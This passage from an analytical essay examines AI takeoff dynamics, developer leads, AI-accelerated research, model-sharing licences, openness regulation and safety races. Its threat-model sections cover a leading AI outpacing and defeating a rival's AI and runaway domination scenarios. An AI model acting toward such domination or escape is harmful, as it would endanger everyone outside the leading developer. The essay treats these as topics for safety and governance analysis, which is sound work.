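d*F*/d*t* = *θ* · 10^*F* · √(*xK*)

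Here *K* is the developer's compute, *x* is the share used for capability research, and *θ* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The factor 10^*F* means the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, because better models help more with the work. The square root means a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months.

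Gan sets the period at 18 months, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He treats it as an input to a scenario rather than an estimate. On this path the leader takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point of the index and about 3 more to finish. A follower three months behind is therefore only halfway when the leader finishes. The positions below come from solving Gan's equation for followers that take the same path later.

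| Months since the leader started | Leader | Follower 1 month behind | Follower 3 months behind | Follower 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

After six months, the gap between the leader and the three-month follower would be 0.06, and an observer might call them level. A year later the gap would be 0.51, although the follower would still be three months behind.

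The length of the takeoff affects the follower's position less than the help that AI gives to research. If the same equation is refitted so that the takeoff lasts 36 months, a follower three months behind is at 0.58 when the leader finishes. If it lasts 9 months, the follower is at 0.34. In the 18-month version, the same follower would be at 0.75 without the factor of 10^*F*, which represents AI's help with research.

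The equation also shows how far shared methods can make up for unequal compute. Gan calculates that a developer that halves its research share finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. Since *x* and *K* enter the equation only as a product, a rival that starts on the same day with the same code and knowledge, but half the leader's compute, would also take 22.1 months. It would be at 0.44 when the leader finished, slightly further behind than a follower with the leader's compute and a three-month lag. Continuous sharing would help the rival, because it could use the leader's discoveries instead of waiting for its own.

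### How much AI is speeding up research now

The best evidence from inside a leading developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models and figures on compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

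The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate of twofold acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative, saying it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make the finding harder to check, but they also suggest that Anthropic has discoveries its rivals could use, which is what one would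 expect from both Hanson's view of innovation and the case for publishing.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It cited its "overall rate of progress" and the models it expected to build rather than the ones it already had.

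Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a document dated a day earlier said Claude Mythos 5.2, then the company's newest model, did not meet the threshold, although the company was unsure. The two statements are compatible because the first is partly a forecast. METR's researchers suspect that the change came earlier. Their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

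Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning having AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company selling shares has an interest in presenting its progress as fast, but METR's team, which had no shares to sell, reached a similar conclusion.

The result surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the plans for handling misalignment risk with different lengths of lead, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

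### A rival explanation

Anthropic may instead have been somewhat late to adopt a method that OpenAI had already used. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models show a similar change only in late 2025. Each company sped up once. The frontier isn't moving about four times as fast as before 2024, as one might expect if AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first.

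Epoch AI found evidence consistent with the first part of this account. Progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of the four capability measures it examined. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted those three measures best, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast.

METR's account partly allows for this explanation of the original change, since its team thought that factors other than AI assistance probably played the larger role in late 2025. The team claims that AI assistance accounts for most of the acceleration now, but its reasons are redacted, so outsiders cannot decide between the two explanations.

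If nostalgebraist is right, a method that gave one company a large advantage reached a competitor within about a year, and the faster progress that followed was steady rather than explosive, which would be closer to what Hanson expected. If AI assistance is now the main cause of the faster pace, each company's progress depends partly on how good its current AI is, so a company that is ahead can use its better AI to extend its lead.

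### What unreleased models add

A company can use its best model for research before anyone outside has access to it. If it holds that model back for *R* months, its advantage over people who have to wait for public models is multiplied by 2^(*R*/*d*).

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, estimated the size of this effect by re-plotting METR's graph of Anthropic's models. Two unreleased models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public ones of the same date on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, worth about three weeks of progress. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, three weeks multiplies the advantage by only 1.14. Kokotajlo's guess that the public hears of new capabilities three to nine months late would multiply it by 1.8 to 5.7. An open model three months behind the best public one would then be behind the true frontier by a factor of 3.2 to 10.

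Holding models back also makes acceleration harder for everyone else to notice. Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic making one large jump and then returning to its usual pace, and that continuing acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. Rivals and governments that rely on public releases might therefore learn that a lead has started to grow only when they have little time left to respond.

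### What could slow it down

Research requires both ideas and experiments, and experiments require compute. Cotra uses this fact to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of research.

AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. Suppose each contributed one unit of progress a year before the acceleration. If compute keeps contributing one unit, better methods must contribute three to double the total from two to four. Cotra estimates that methods would need to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about the original estimate.

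She then assumes that discovering methods depends equally on labour and experimental compute, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If experimental compute stays the same, making discovery two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her figure to around ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

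If she is right, a tenfold increase in research labour has only doubled the pace of progress. Another tenfold increase would do even less if experiments became the main constraint. Suppose experiments take 40% of a research project's time, and AI makes everything else instantaneous. The project would then go 2.5 times as fast, and better thinking by the AI could speed it up further only by reducing the number of experiments.

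Even so, Cotra warns that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The compute bottleneck may slow followers more than leaders, because the companies with the best models usually have more compute for experiments.

Estimates of the speed-up in research labour are uncertain. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, stresses that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's output more than doubles in all his models, but some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

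AI is also weaker at parts of research where nobody can quickly check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The choice of a research direction is also hard to check quickly. If AI improves slowly at choosing promising directions, human judgement will limit the pace of research even when writing code and running experiments take almost no human effort.

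AI's progress on work inside companies may be slower than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. This slower growth affects the value of a lead more than the low starting level does, because any lag matters less when the doubling time is longer.

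### Using the leader's own AI to catch up

Self-improvement may not make the American lead over China permanent, though some people expect it to. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, and companies other than its developer can benefit from that help. Suppose a leader uses one model to develop a second, uses the second to develop a third, and then sells access to the third. A follower can buy access and use the third model as a researcher on its own next model, without having paid for the two earlier steps. If the follower had enough compute and the leader were slow to use its own product, the follower could even overtake the leader.

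A leader can prevent this by keeping its strongest model for internal use and selling a weaker or more specialised one. It can also limit how much each customer may use, because a follower would need many copies of the model doing research at once, and a few conversations a day would help very little. Both measures reduce the leader's revenue. The leader also has to guard against theft, because a thief with the weights could run as many copies as its own machines allow.

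Publishing the weights helps followers the most, because they could use the model for their own research without limits or monitoring. It also does the most to keep a runaway from benefiting only one developer, but only if the leader publishes the model it uses itself.

### When a lead becomes domination

In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo and others, companies automate AI research and superintelligence follows within a few years. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"* criticizes the scenario for almost ignoring open models, and asks how a model could be terrifying in 2027 but not worth mentioning a year later, when anyone could download its equal. A commenter on the post wrote that a one-year lag "means irrelevance" during an intelligence explosion.

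One of the scenario's authors replied, without much confidence, that by then many superintelligent AIs would be working in the economy and the military. These AIs could probably find a group planning an attack with the older model, or limit the damage if the attack succeeded. This argument makes relative capability decisive, and it assumes that someone uses the leading AIs to protect everybody else, which a developer interested in domination might not do. When asked for evidence that a one-year lag would make a model irrelevant, the author said the answer depended on the speed of takeoff and referred to the scenario's own supporting research.

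The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model when a lead in time lets one AI defeat another. In the simplest version, each AI begins preparing once its own takeoff is complete, the first to attack and the second to defend. The first AI prevails if the time it needs to prepare its attack is shorter than its lead plus the time the second needs to prepare its defence. Suppose an attack takes 60 days to prepare and a defence takes 20. A lead of 90 days is enough, because the attack is ready on day 60 and the defence is not ready until day 110. A lead of 30 days is too short, because the defence is ready on day 50.

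The length of the takeoff does not affect this comparison, because both AIs go through the same process and a longer takeoff delays attack and defence equally. A slow takeoff could therefore still end in domination if attacks were quick to prepare, and a fast one might not if the follower could defend itself in time. On this account, the critic's first condition is too simple, since a runaway can upset the balance only if the leader can act within the time it has gained.

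Speed may still matter indirectly. An AI that keeps improving after takeoff could shorten its preparations for an attack from months to days, and it would be better at this work than the follower's AI throughout the lag. On Gan's path, a follower three months behind would, with the same research effort, still be progressing at less than a third of the leader's pace when the leader finished. Whether the follower could prepare a defence in that time would depend on the kind of attack.

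## Whether developers can be held to sharing their discoveries

A follower needs access to the leader's advances before it can use them. It can get some through distillation without the leader's consent, but only from models that the leader lets others use. The second condition in the 2010 LessWrong exchange was therefore that somebody enforces sharing, and the critic gave this a probability of 0.2. Developers might also share without an enforcer if each expected to lose more than it gained by hiding a discovery.

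### The sharing game

In a simple example, two developers each make one discovery per round. A developer gains 4 from each discovery it uses and loses 3 for each discovery its rival uses, because that strengthens the rival. Each developer always uses its own discovery, and uses its rival's if the rival publishes it.

If both share, each gains 8 from using two discoveries and loses 6 because its rival also uses two, which leaves 2. If both hide, each gains 4 and loses 3, which leaves 1. A developer that hides while the other shares gets 8 − 3 = 5, and the one that shares gets 4 − 6 = −2.

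| | Payoff if the other shares | Payoff if the other hides |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that shares | 2 | −2 |
| A developer that hides | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, the two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 more by hiding its discoveries than by sharing them, whatever the other does, so both hide and get 1 each. If both had shared, each would have got 2.

Repeated play can change the result, because a developer that hides in one round may lose the other's discoveries in later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to the present one. Suppose each developer shares until it catches the other hiding, then hides in every later round. Sharing throughout is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). Hiding is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good if 2 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies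 to δ ≥ 3/4.

This assumes that the other developer notices straight away. If noticing takes *k* rounds, the hider collects 5 in each of them, and the requirement becomes δ^*k* ≥ 3/4. For *k* = 6, δ has to be at least about 0.95.

δ is lower when the race may end soon, because it includes the chance that there will be a next round. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last one that matters, δ can't exceed 0.9, however patient the developers are. The table treats each round as a month and assumes that developers discount the future only because the race might end.

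| Months before the other notices | Lowest δ that sustains sharing | Average length of race this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 4 months |
| 3 | 0.91 | 11 months |
| 6 | 0.95 | 21 months |
| 9 | 0.97 | 32 months |

Kokotajlo guesses that the public hears of new capabilities three to nine months late, which covers most of this range. A developer that expected the race to last another 18 months on average, the length of Gan's takeoff scenario, would share only if hiding were discovered within about five months. If both developers know which round is the last, neither ever shares. Neither can retaliate after the last round, so both hide in it. That leaves no future sharing to lose by hiding in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

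The requirement also depends on the numbers 4 and 3. If a discovery is worth *v* to its user and sets the rival back by *c*, the requirement is δ ≥ *c*/*v*. Two companies in a growing market may both profit from a better technique, so *c* can be well below *v*. In a contest for dominance, one side's gain is nearly the other's loss, so *c* is close to *v* and almost no realistic δ is high enough.

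A developer that is well ahead may prefer that neither side shares. If it makes four discoveries per round and its rival makes two, it gets 6 when both share and 10 when both hide their discoveries. With these payoffs, the leader gains from mutual sharing only if its rival makes more than three-quarters as many discoveries as it does, so the game favours sharing between developers that are already nearly level.

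Retaliation is also harder to target when there are more than two developers. Anyone can read a published discovery, so a developer can punish another for hiding its discoveries only by withholding its own from everyone. A private club that exchanged discoveries and expelled members for hiding theirs could punish more precisely, but that would no longer be open release.

### Copyleft and its trigger

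Programmers have long had a legal device, called copyleft, for making people share. A copyleft licence lets anyone use and change a work, on condition that they pass on their own versions under the same terms. The best-known example is the GNU General Public License (GPL), from 1989. Copyleft works because people need the author's permission to copy a copyrighted program, so the author can attach a condition to that permission.

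Under version 2 of the GNU GPL, developers who modify a program have to share their source code only if they release the modified version. According to the GNU Project's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL*, a company can modify a program and use it internally without publishing the changes. It can also run its version on a server and let customers use it over a network without giving them the source code, because they never receive a copy of the program.

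A stricter licence, the GNU Affero GPL (AGPL), closes the second gap. Anyone who runs a modified program on a server for others to use must let those users download the source code of that version, as the GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* explains. But the first gap remains, and it matters most for the balance among developers. A company that improves a copyleft model and uses it only for its own research has no outside users, so the licence doesn't require it to share anything. In a runaway, its improvements would be most valuable while it was using them only internally.

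Lawyers also disagree about whether these terms work for models. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *They’ve Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, built a program that applies the terms of common licences to steps such as combining two models. In one test, a company merged an AGPL model with a GPL model and sold access to the result, and the AGPL required it to disclose the source. The company did not have to do so if it sold text generated by the merged model, or if it offered the unmodified AGPL model as a service. The researchers worked with a law firm to draft new licences for models, one of which requires disclosure even when a company only offers the model as a service.

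A few licences explicitly cover model weights. The Fair AI Public License, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, counts checkpoints (copies saved during training) as part of the model and has special terms for access over a network. It leaves out training datasets, so a rival might not be able to rebuild the model even if the developer complied fully.

All these licences may lack a legal basis if nobody owns a copyright in the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes no settled precedent, but considers weights less likely than code to qualify for copyright, because copyright requires a human author. Without copyright, the terms would probably bind only as a contract, which would not cover someone who got the weights elsewhere and never agreed to it.

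### Proposals for AI copyleft

*The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching the duty to the training data instead. Programmers would publish code under a licence that extends to any generative model trained on it. Such a model could count as a derivative work of the code, according to Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development*. Because people wrote the code, this proposal depends less on whether anyone can own the weights. It could also apply to a developer that never set out to use an open model.

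But such licences bind only developers who need the programmers' permission. *Share Alike and ML*, a University of Amsterdam study, examines how these licences interact with European exceptions that allow text and data mining. Where an exception already permits training, a developer can rely on it and ignore the licence. The study also notes that it is difficult to trace which works a developer used. Shanklin and colleagues accept that open models can be misused directly, and want other regulation alongside their licence.

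AI also makes copyleft easier to evade. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes how the maintainer of chardet, a program that recognises text encodings, used an AI coding agent in March 2026 to rewrite it in about five working days. He then released the new version under a permissive licence, which does not require users to share their changes. A comparison found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. The original author objected that the maintainer knew the old code too well to claim independence, and no court has decided the matter. The paper argues that copyleft worked because complying with it cost less than rewriting a large program, and that AI is removing that difference.

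Developers near the frontier have little reason to choose copyleft. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, which requires large commercial users to credit Moonshot but not to publish their improvements. Developers often neglect even simple duties like this. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit cited in Yuskeselieva's *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* (2026), found that 95.8% of models labelled permissive on Hugging Face lacked the licence text that such licences require. If so many developers omit a text file, a licence alone is unlikely to make them share a valuable discovery.

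### Why firms open models and how they respond to a mandate

A government could instead require openness by law. There are two economic models of how firms would respond, but both are more about a firm's dealings with its customers than about a race for power.

In Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, a generalist has a base model of performance *α*₀ and chooses its openness, *ω*, on a scale from 0 to 1. A specialist then improves the model to *α*₁, and the improved model earns revenue equal to its performance. The generalist's payoff is

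(*εω* + *s*(1 − *ω*))*α*₁ − *α*₀*ω* − *cα*₁(1 − *ω*)

The first term is the generalist's reward, which comes partly from reputation (*ε*) and partly from its share of the revenue (*s*). More openness shifts the reward from revenue to reputation. The second term is the cost of documenting and releasing the model safely, and the third is the cost of running it for customers. If openness falls below a legal threshold, *θ*, the generalist also pays a penalty, *p*. A more open model costs the specialist less to improve, and the specialist's best choice is *α*₁ = *α*₀ + *ω*(1 − *s*(1 − *ω*) − *cω*)/2.

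Suppose *s* = *ε* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, with no regulation. With a weak base model (*α*₀ = 0.1), the generalist earns 0.175 if the model is fully open and only about 0.04 if it is almost closed. With a strong one (*α*₀ = 1), the generalist loses 0.275 if it is fully open and earns about 0.40 if it is almost closed. In both cases, full openness leads the specialist to add 0.45 to the model's performance. That gain is enough to make openness more profitable for the weak model, but it doesn't cover the cost of releasing the strong one. Qiu and colleagues find the same general pattern and say that it matches the market, where companies such as Google publish weaker models and keep stronger ones closed.

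A mandate can backfire. If the law required full openness from the owner of the strong model and set a penalty above 0.40, the owner would do best not to release the model. An openness threshold of 0.3 with a penalty of 0.3 would work better, because the owner would earn 0.17 by complying and 0.10 by paying the penalty. These figures assume that an owner who withholds a model earns nothing from it, which understates the appeal of withholding, because a frontier developer can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. A mandate that applied only on release would therefore encourage the strongest developers to keep their best models for themselves.

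The result depends on assuming that a developer's losses from openness rise in proportion to performance while its reward from reputation is limited. A developer that earns money in other ways, as Meta did in 2024, could have good reason to publish a strong model.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds competition over time. An incumbent developer sets a fee and a level of openness in the first period. A deployer, such as a company making a coding tool, adapts the incumbent's model for its own customers. In the second period, the deployer can switch to a new entrant's model. Openness makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt, but the published tools and documents also make the entrant's model easier to adopt. Experience with the incumbent's model discourages switching because it makes staying cheaper.

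The incumbent's best strategy depends on how much the deployer learns from experience:

| How much experience favours staying | Fee | Openness | What the incumbent is trying to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | High | Full | Earn what it can before the deployer leaves |
| More | High | Restricted | Make switching harder |
| A great deal | Low | Greater, but still partial | Encourage use, so that experience keeps the deployer |

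If the government requires full openness from an incumbent using the low-fee strategy, the entrant becomes so attractive that the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer. The incumbent then stops investing in the relationship and raises its fee, and the deployer may adapt the model less than before, despite the greater openness. Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap if this loss exceeds the later benefit of an easier switch. The trap can disappear if most of the deployer's experience carries over to another model.

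This mandate might still keep developers in balance. It lowers total welfare in the trap, but it does so by helping the entrant take the incumbent's customer. However, Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the base models fixed, so their result can't show whether the entrant would catch up technically. Such a mandate also covers information about a product, so a company could comply while hiding the research behind its next model.

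### How firm commitments to openness have been

OpenAI retreated from openness gradually. In its 2018 charter, it still promised to publish most of its research, but warned that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, and held back the full version until November because of the risk of misuse. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave no details in its report of the model's size, hardware, training compute or data, citing both safety and "the competitive landscape". *The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023) traces this history and quotes Sutskever as saying of the earlier policy, "Flat out, we were wrong."

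Sutskever had already written in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer, so this was less of a reversal than it sounded. But outsiders who had relied on the public promise had no way to enforce it. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a model called gpt-oss but kept its flagship models closed, as Qiu and colleagues' model predicts for a company whose strongest product can earn money without outside help.

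Whether Meta released its models openly depended on what it was selling. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) warned that companies like Meta could stop releasing models, or restrict future licences, at any time. Nine months later, in April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights, offering it through its own apps and a paid interface for developers. Zuckerberg's 2024 reason for openness no longer applied once Meta was selling access. Meta signed the statement in favour of open weights that July, which suggests that a company's current position is a poor guide to its next release.

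Chinese developers have kept publishing strong models. By August 2026, users had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, according to figures that Xu and colleagues cite. Alibaba also charges customers to run Qwen on its cloud service, so releasing the weights for free can bring it paying customers. These companies may have less reason to publish if they take the lead, since they may be publishing partly because they trail the frontier and need users. The Chinese government may also decide whether they publish.

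### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and exporters of open-source technology would have a simpler licensing process.

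According to the Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China would ban outright the export of the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

The draft's open-source rules are lenient towards what developers have already published but less clear about future releases. If developers needed even a simplified licence to release a new model's weights for the first time, the government could block that release. A company could still sell foreigners access to the same model without a licence. The draft might therefore move Chinese developers from publishing weights towards selling a service, even though the ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

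According to AsiaOne, Chinese authorities had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. The ministry took comments on the draft rules until 15 November, and exporters have to register certain technology transfers while they wait for the final version. Only governments have much power to make developers in their countries share discoveries, and the draft would give China's government more power to stop them from sharing abroad.

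### What an inspector would need to see

An inspector enforcing a sharing rule would have to find out what a developer had withheld. Outsiders can sometimes tell when a company has used somebody else's work. When the coding company Cursor launched a model in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a developer discovered this within hours from data that Cursor's service returned. Yuskeselieva also describes a method by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena that tests whether one model derives from another by querying both over a network. When it reported a match, it was right 90–95% of the time. These methods identify the shared starting point but not what the company added to it.

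To find an addition, the inspector could try to rebuild the model from what the developer had published. If the rebuilt model is weaker than the original, something is missing. Hatta argues that this kind of reproducibility should take over the role of copyleft, and lists what it requires:

- the exact training data, and the code that prepared it;
- every training setting, the random starting values and the saved checkpoints;
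- the software versions and hardware, since different chips can round numbers differently;
- for an AI that modifies itself, a signed log of each change, which nobody can alter afterwards.

Rebuilding a model exactly is possible in principle. Hatta cites researchers who exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model. Much larger models are harder to reproduce, because computers may add the same numbers in a different order each time. One laboratory made a language model give identical answers in 1,000 runs, at first with a 61.5% loss of speed, which another team reduced to about 34%. Repeating a frontier training run would take as much compute as the original, so Hatta suggests that inspectors rebuild only samples of it. He accepts that demanding full reproducibility from most developers of trillion-parameter models is unrealistic at present. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee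 that an AI which rewrites its own training code will remain checkable.

Rebuilding a declared model can expose a gap in the developer's account of it, but the developer might have a better model that it has not declared. The inspector would therefore need records of every chip and what it was doing. A company with 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If it can account for only 80% of these, the remaining 20% is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly as much as Epoch's speculative estimate for training GPT-5. The company might have used the missing operations to serve customers or run experiments that failed, so the inspector would also have to see the logs of that work and talk to the staff.

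Compute records would not reveal a discovery that needs little compute, such as a better way to choose training data. The inspector could look for its effects by comparing each model's performance with what published methods achieve with the same amount of compute. A large unexplained advantage would suggest a hidden technique but not identify it, and a small advantage could be mistaken for luck or good engineering.

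During its assessment of Anthropic, METR's team saw evidence that Anthropic then redacted, which suggests that inspectors may find secrets more easily than they can release them. An inspector enforcing a sharing rule would need the right to publish such evidence, or at least to pass it to rivals. No developer has granted an outside evaluator that right.

Inspectors also have to penalize the developers they catch. In the sharing game, a developer gains 3 per round by hiding its discoveries, so an inspector with a 10% chance of catching the developer would have to impose a penalty of at least 30. The inspector would also have to collect the penalty before the developer became powerful enough to refuse.

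## Whether evenly matched developers race or hold back

Developers would need less policing if being closely matched made them careful. The critic in the 2010 LessWrong exchange doubted that it would, and gave only a 0.05 probability that competing AIs would stay in a stable equilibrium of power throughout their advance. That equilibrium could fail before anyone builds a dominant AI, because each developer might skimp on safety for fear that another will finish first. Economists and AI researchers study this danger with race models, mathematical games in which developers choose between speed and safety. In some models a closer race is more dangerous, and in others evenly matched developers slow down together. The results depend mostly on what a developer can gain by hurrying and how soon its rivals would notice.

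### When cutting safety can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out one of the simplest race models. Each of *n* developers has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A developer's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

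A developer gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much developers mind losing. At *e* = 0 they don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the developers know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing safety just below *s* − Δ. Winning would give it a payoff of about *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore holds back if *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*.

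The haste objection to open release can be expressed mathematically. With enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the winner's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 75%. If the two developers are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions.

Under the same formula, open release might compensate for the lead it removes by reducing enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Because the winner's safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, publication that halved both would leave safety unchanged. They don't estimate how much sharing would reduce enmity, and rivals who publish to damage one another's business, as some open-weight developers may do, are unlikely to become friendlier.

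Sharing the winnings is a more direct way to lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a pledge by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose each developer pledges half and rates the donations at 0.4 on the same scale as enmity, where 0 is as good as keeping the money and 1 is as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity is then multiplied by (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.625, which lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5. This lets a leader ahead by 0.4 adopt a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.5, although nobody's capability has changed. However, a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal attempt to enforce the pledge.

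### What developers know about one another

Safety is higher in this model when developers know less. If they don't even know their own capabilities, they all choose the same *s*. A developer that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so its expected gain is ε*es*/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous if it did, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), and developers choose complete safety if that figure is above 1. More developers therefore mean less safety, since each is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter.

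This table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 2, which makes differences in capability fairly important compared with differences in safety.

| Developers and enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 developers, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 developers, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
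| 5 developers, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 developers, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A leader that knows its rival is close will cut safety to stay ahead. If it knows the rival is far behind, it can be completely safe, but safety can't go any higher than that, so the safety gained in these cases doesn't make up for the safety lost when the rival is close.

However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low. With two developers and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if everything is public and 78% if each developer knows only its own capability. Extra developers can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability, because only weak developers then take risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two developers to five lowers the chance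 of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

Publication could also make developers' capabilities more alike, which has the same effect as reducing μ. With two developers, full enmity and full information, reducing μ from 2 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

### When nobody can get ahead

Gan reaches a much more favourable result for openness using the same takeoff path that showed how a fixed lag can become more important over time. In his model, each developer decides what share of its compute to spend on capability research, while safety research always gets 5%. A catastrophe caused by any developer ruins all of them. Otherwise, one developer wins a commercial prize, and finishing early improves a developer's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so slower developers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability.

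Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The value of a month, *V*, is the amount by which *H* falls if all developers take a month longer. For example, when *V* is 8.3%, one more month lowers a 75% probability of catastrophe to about 73%.

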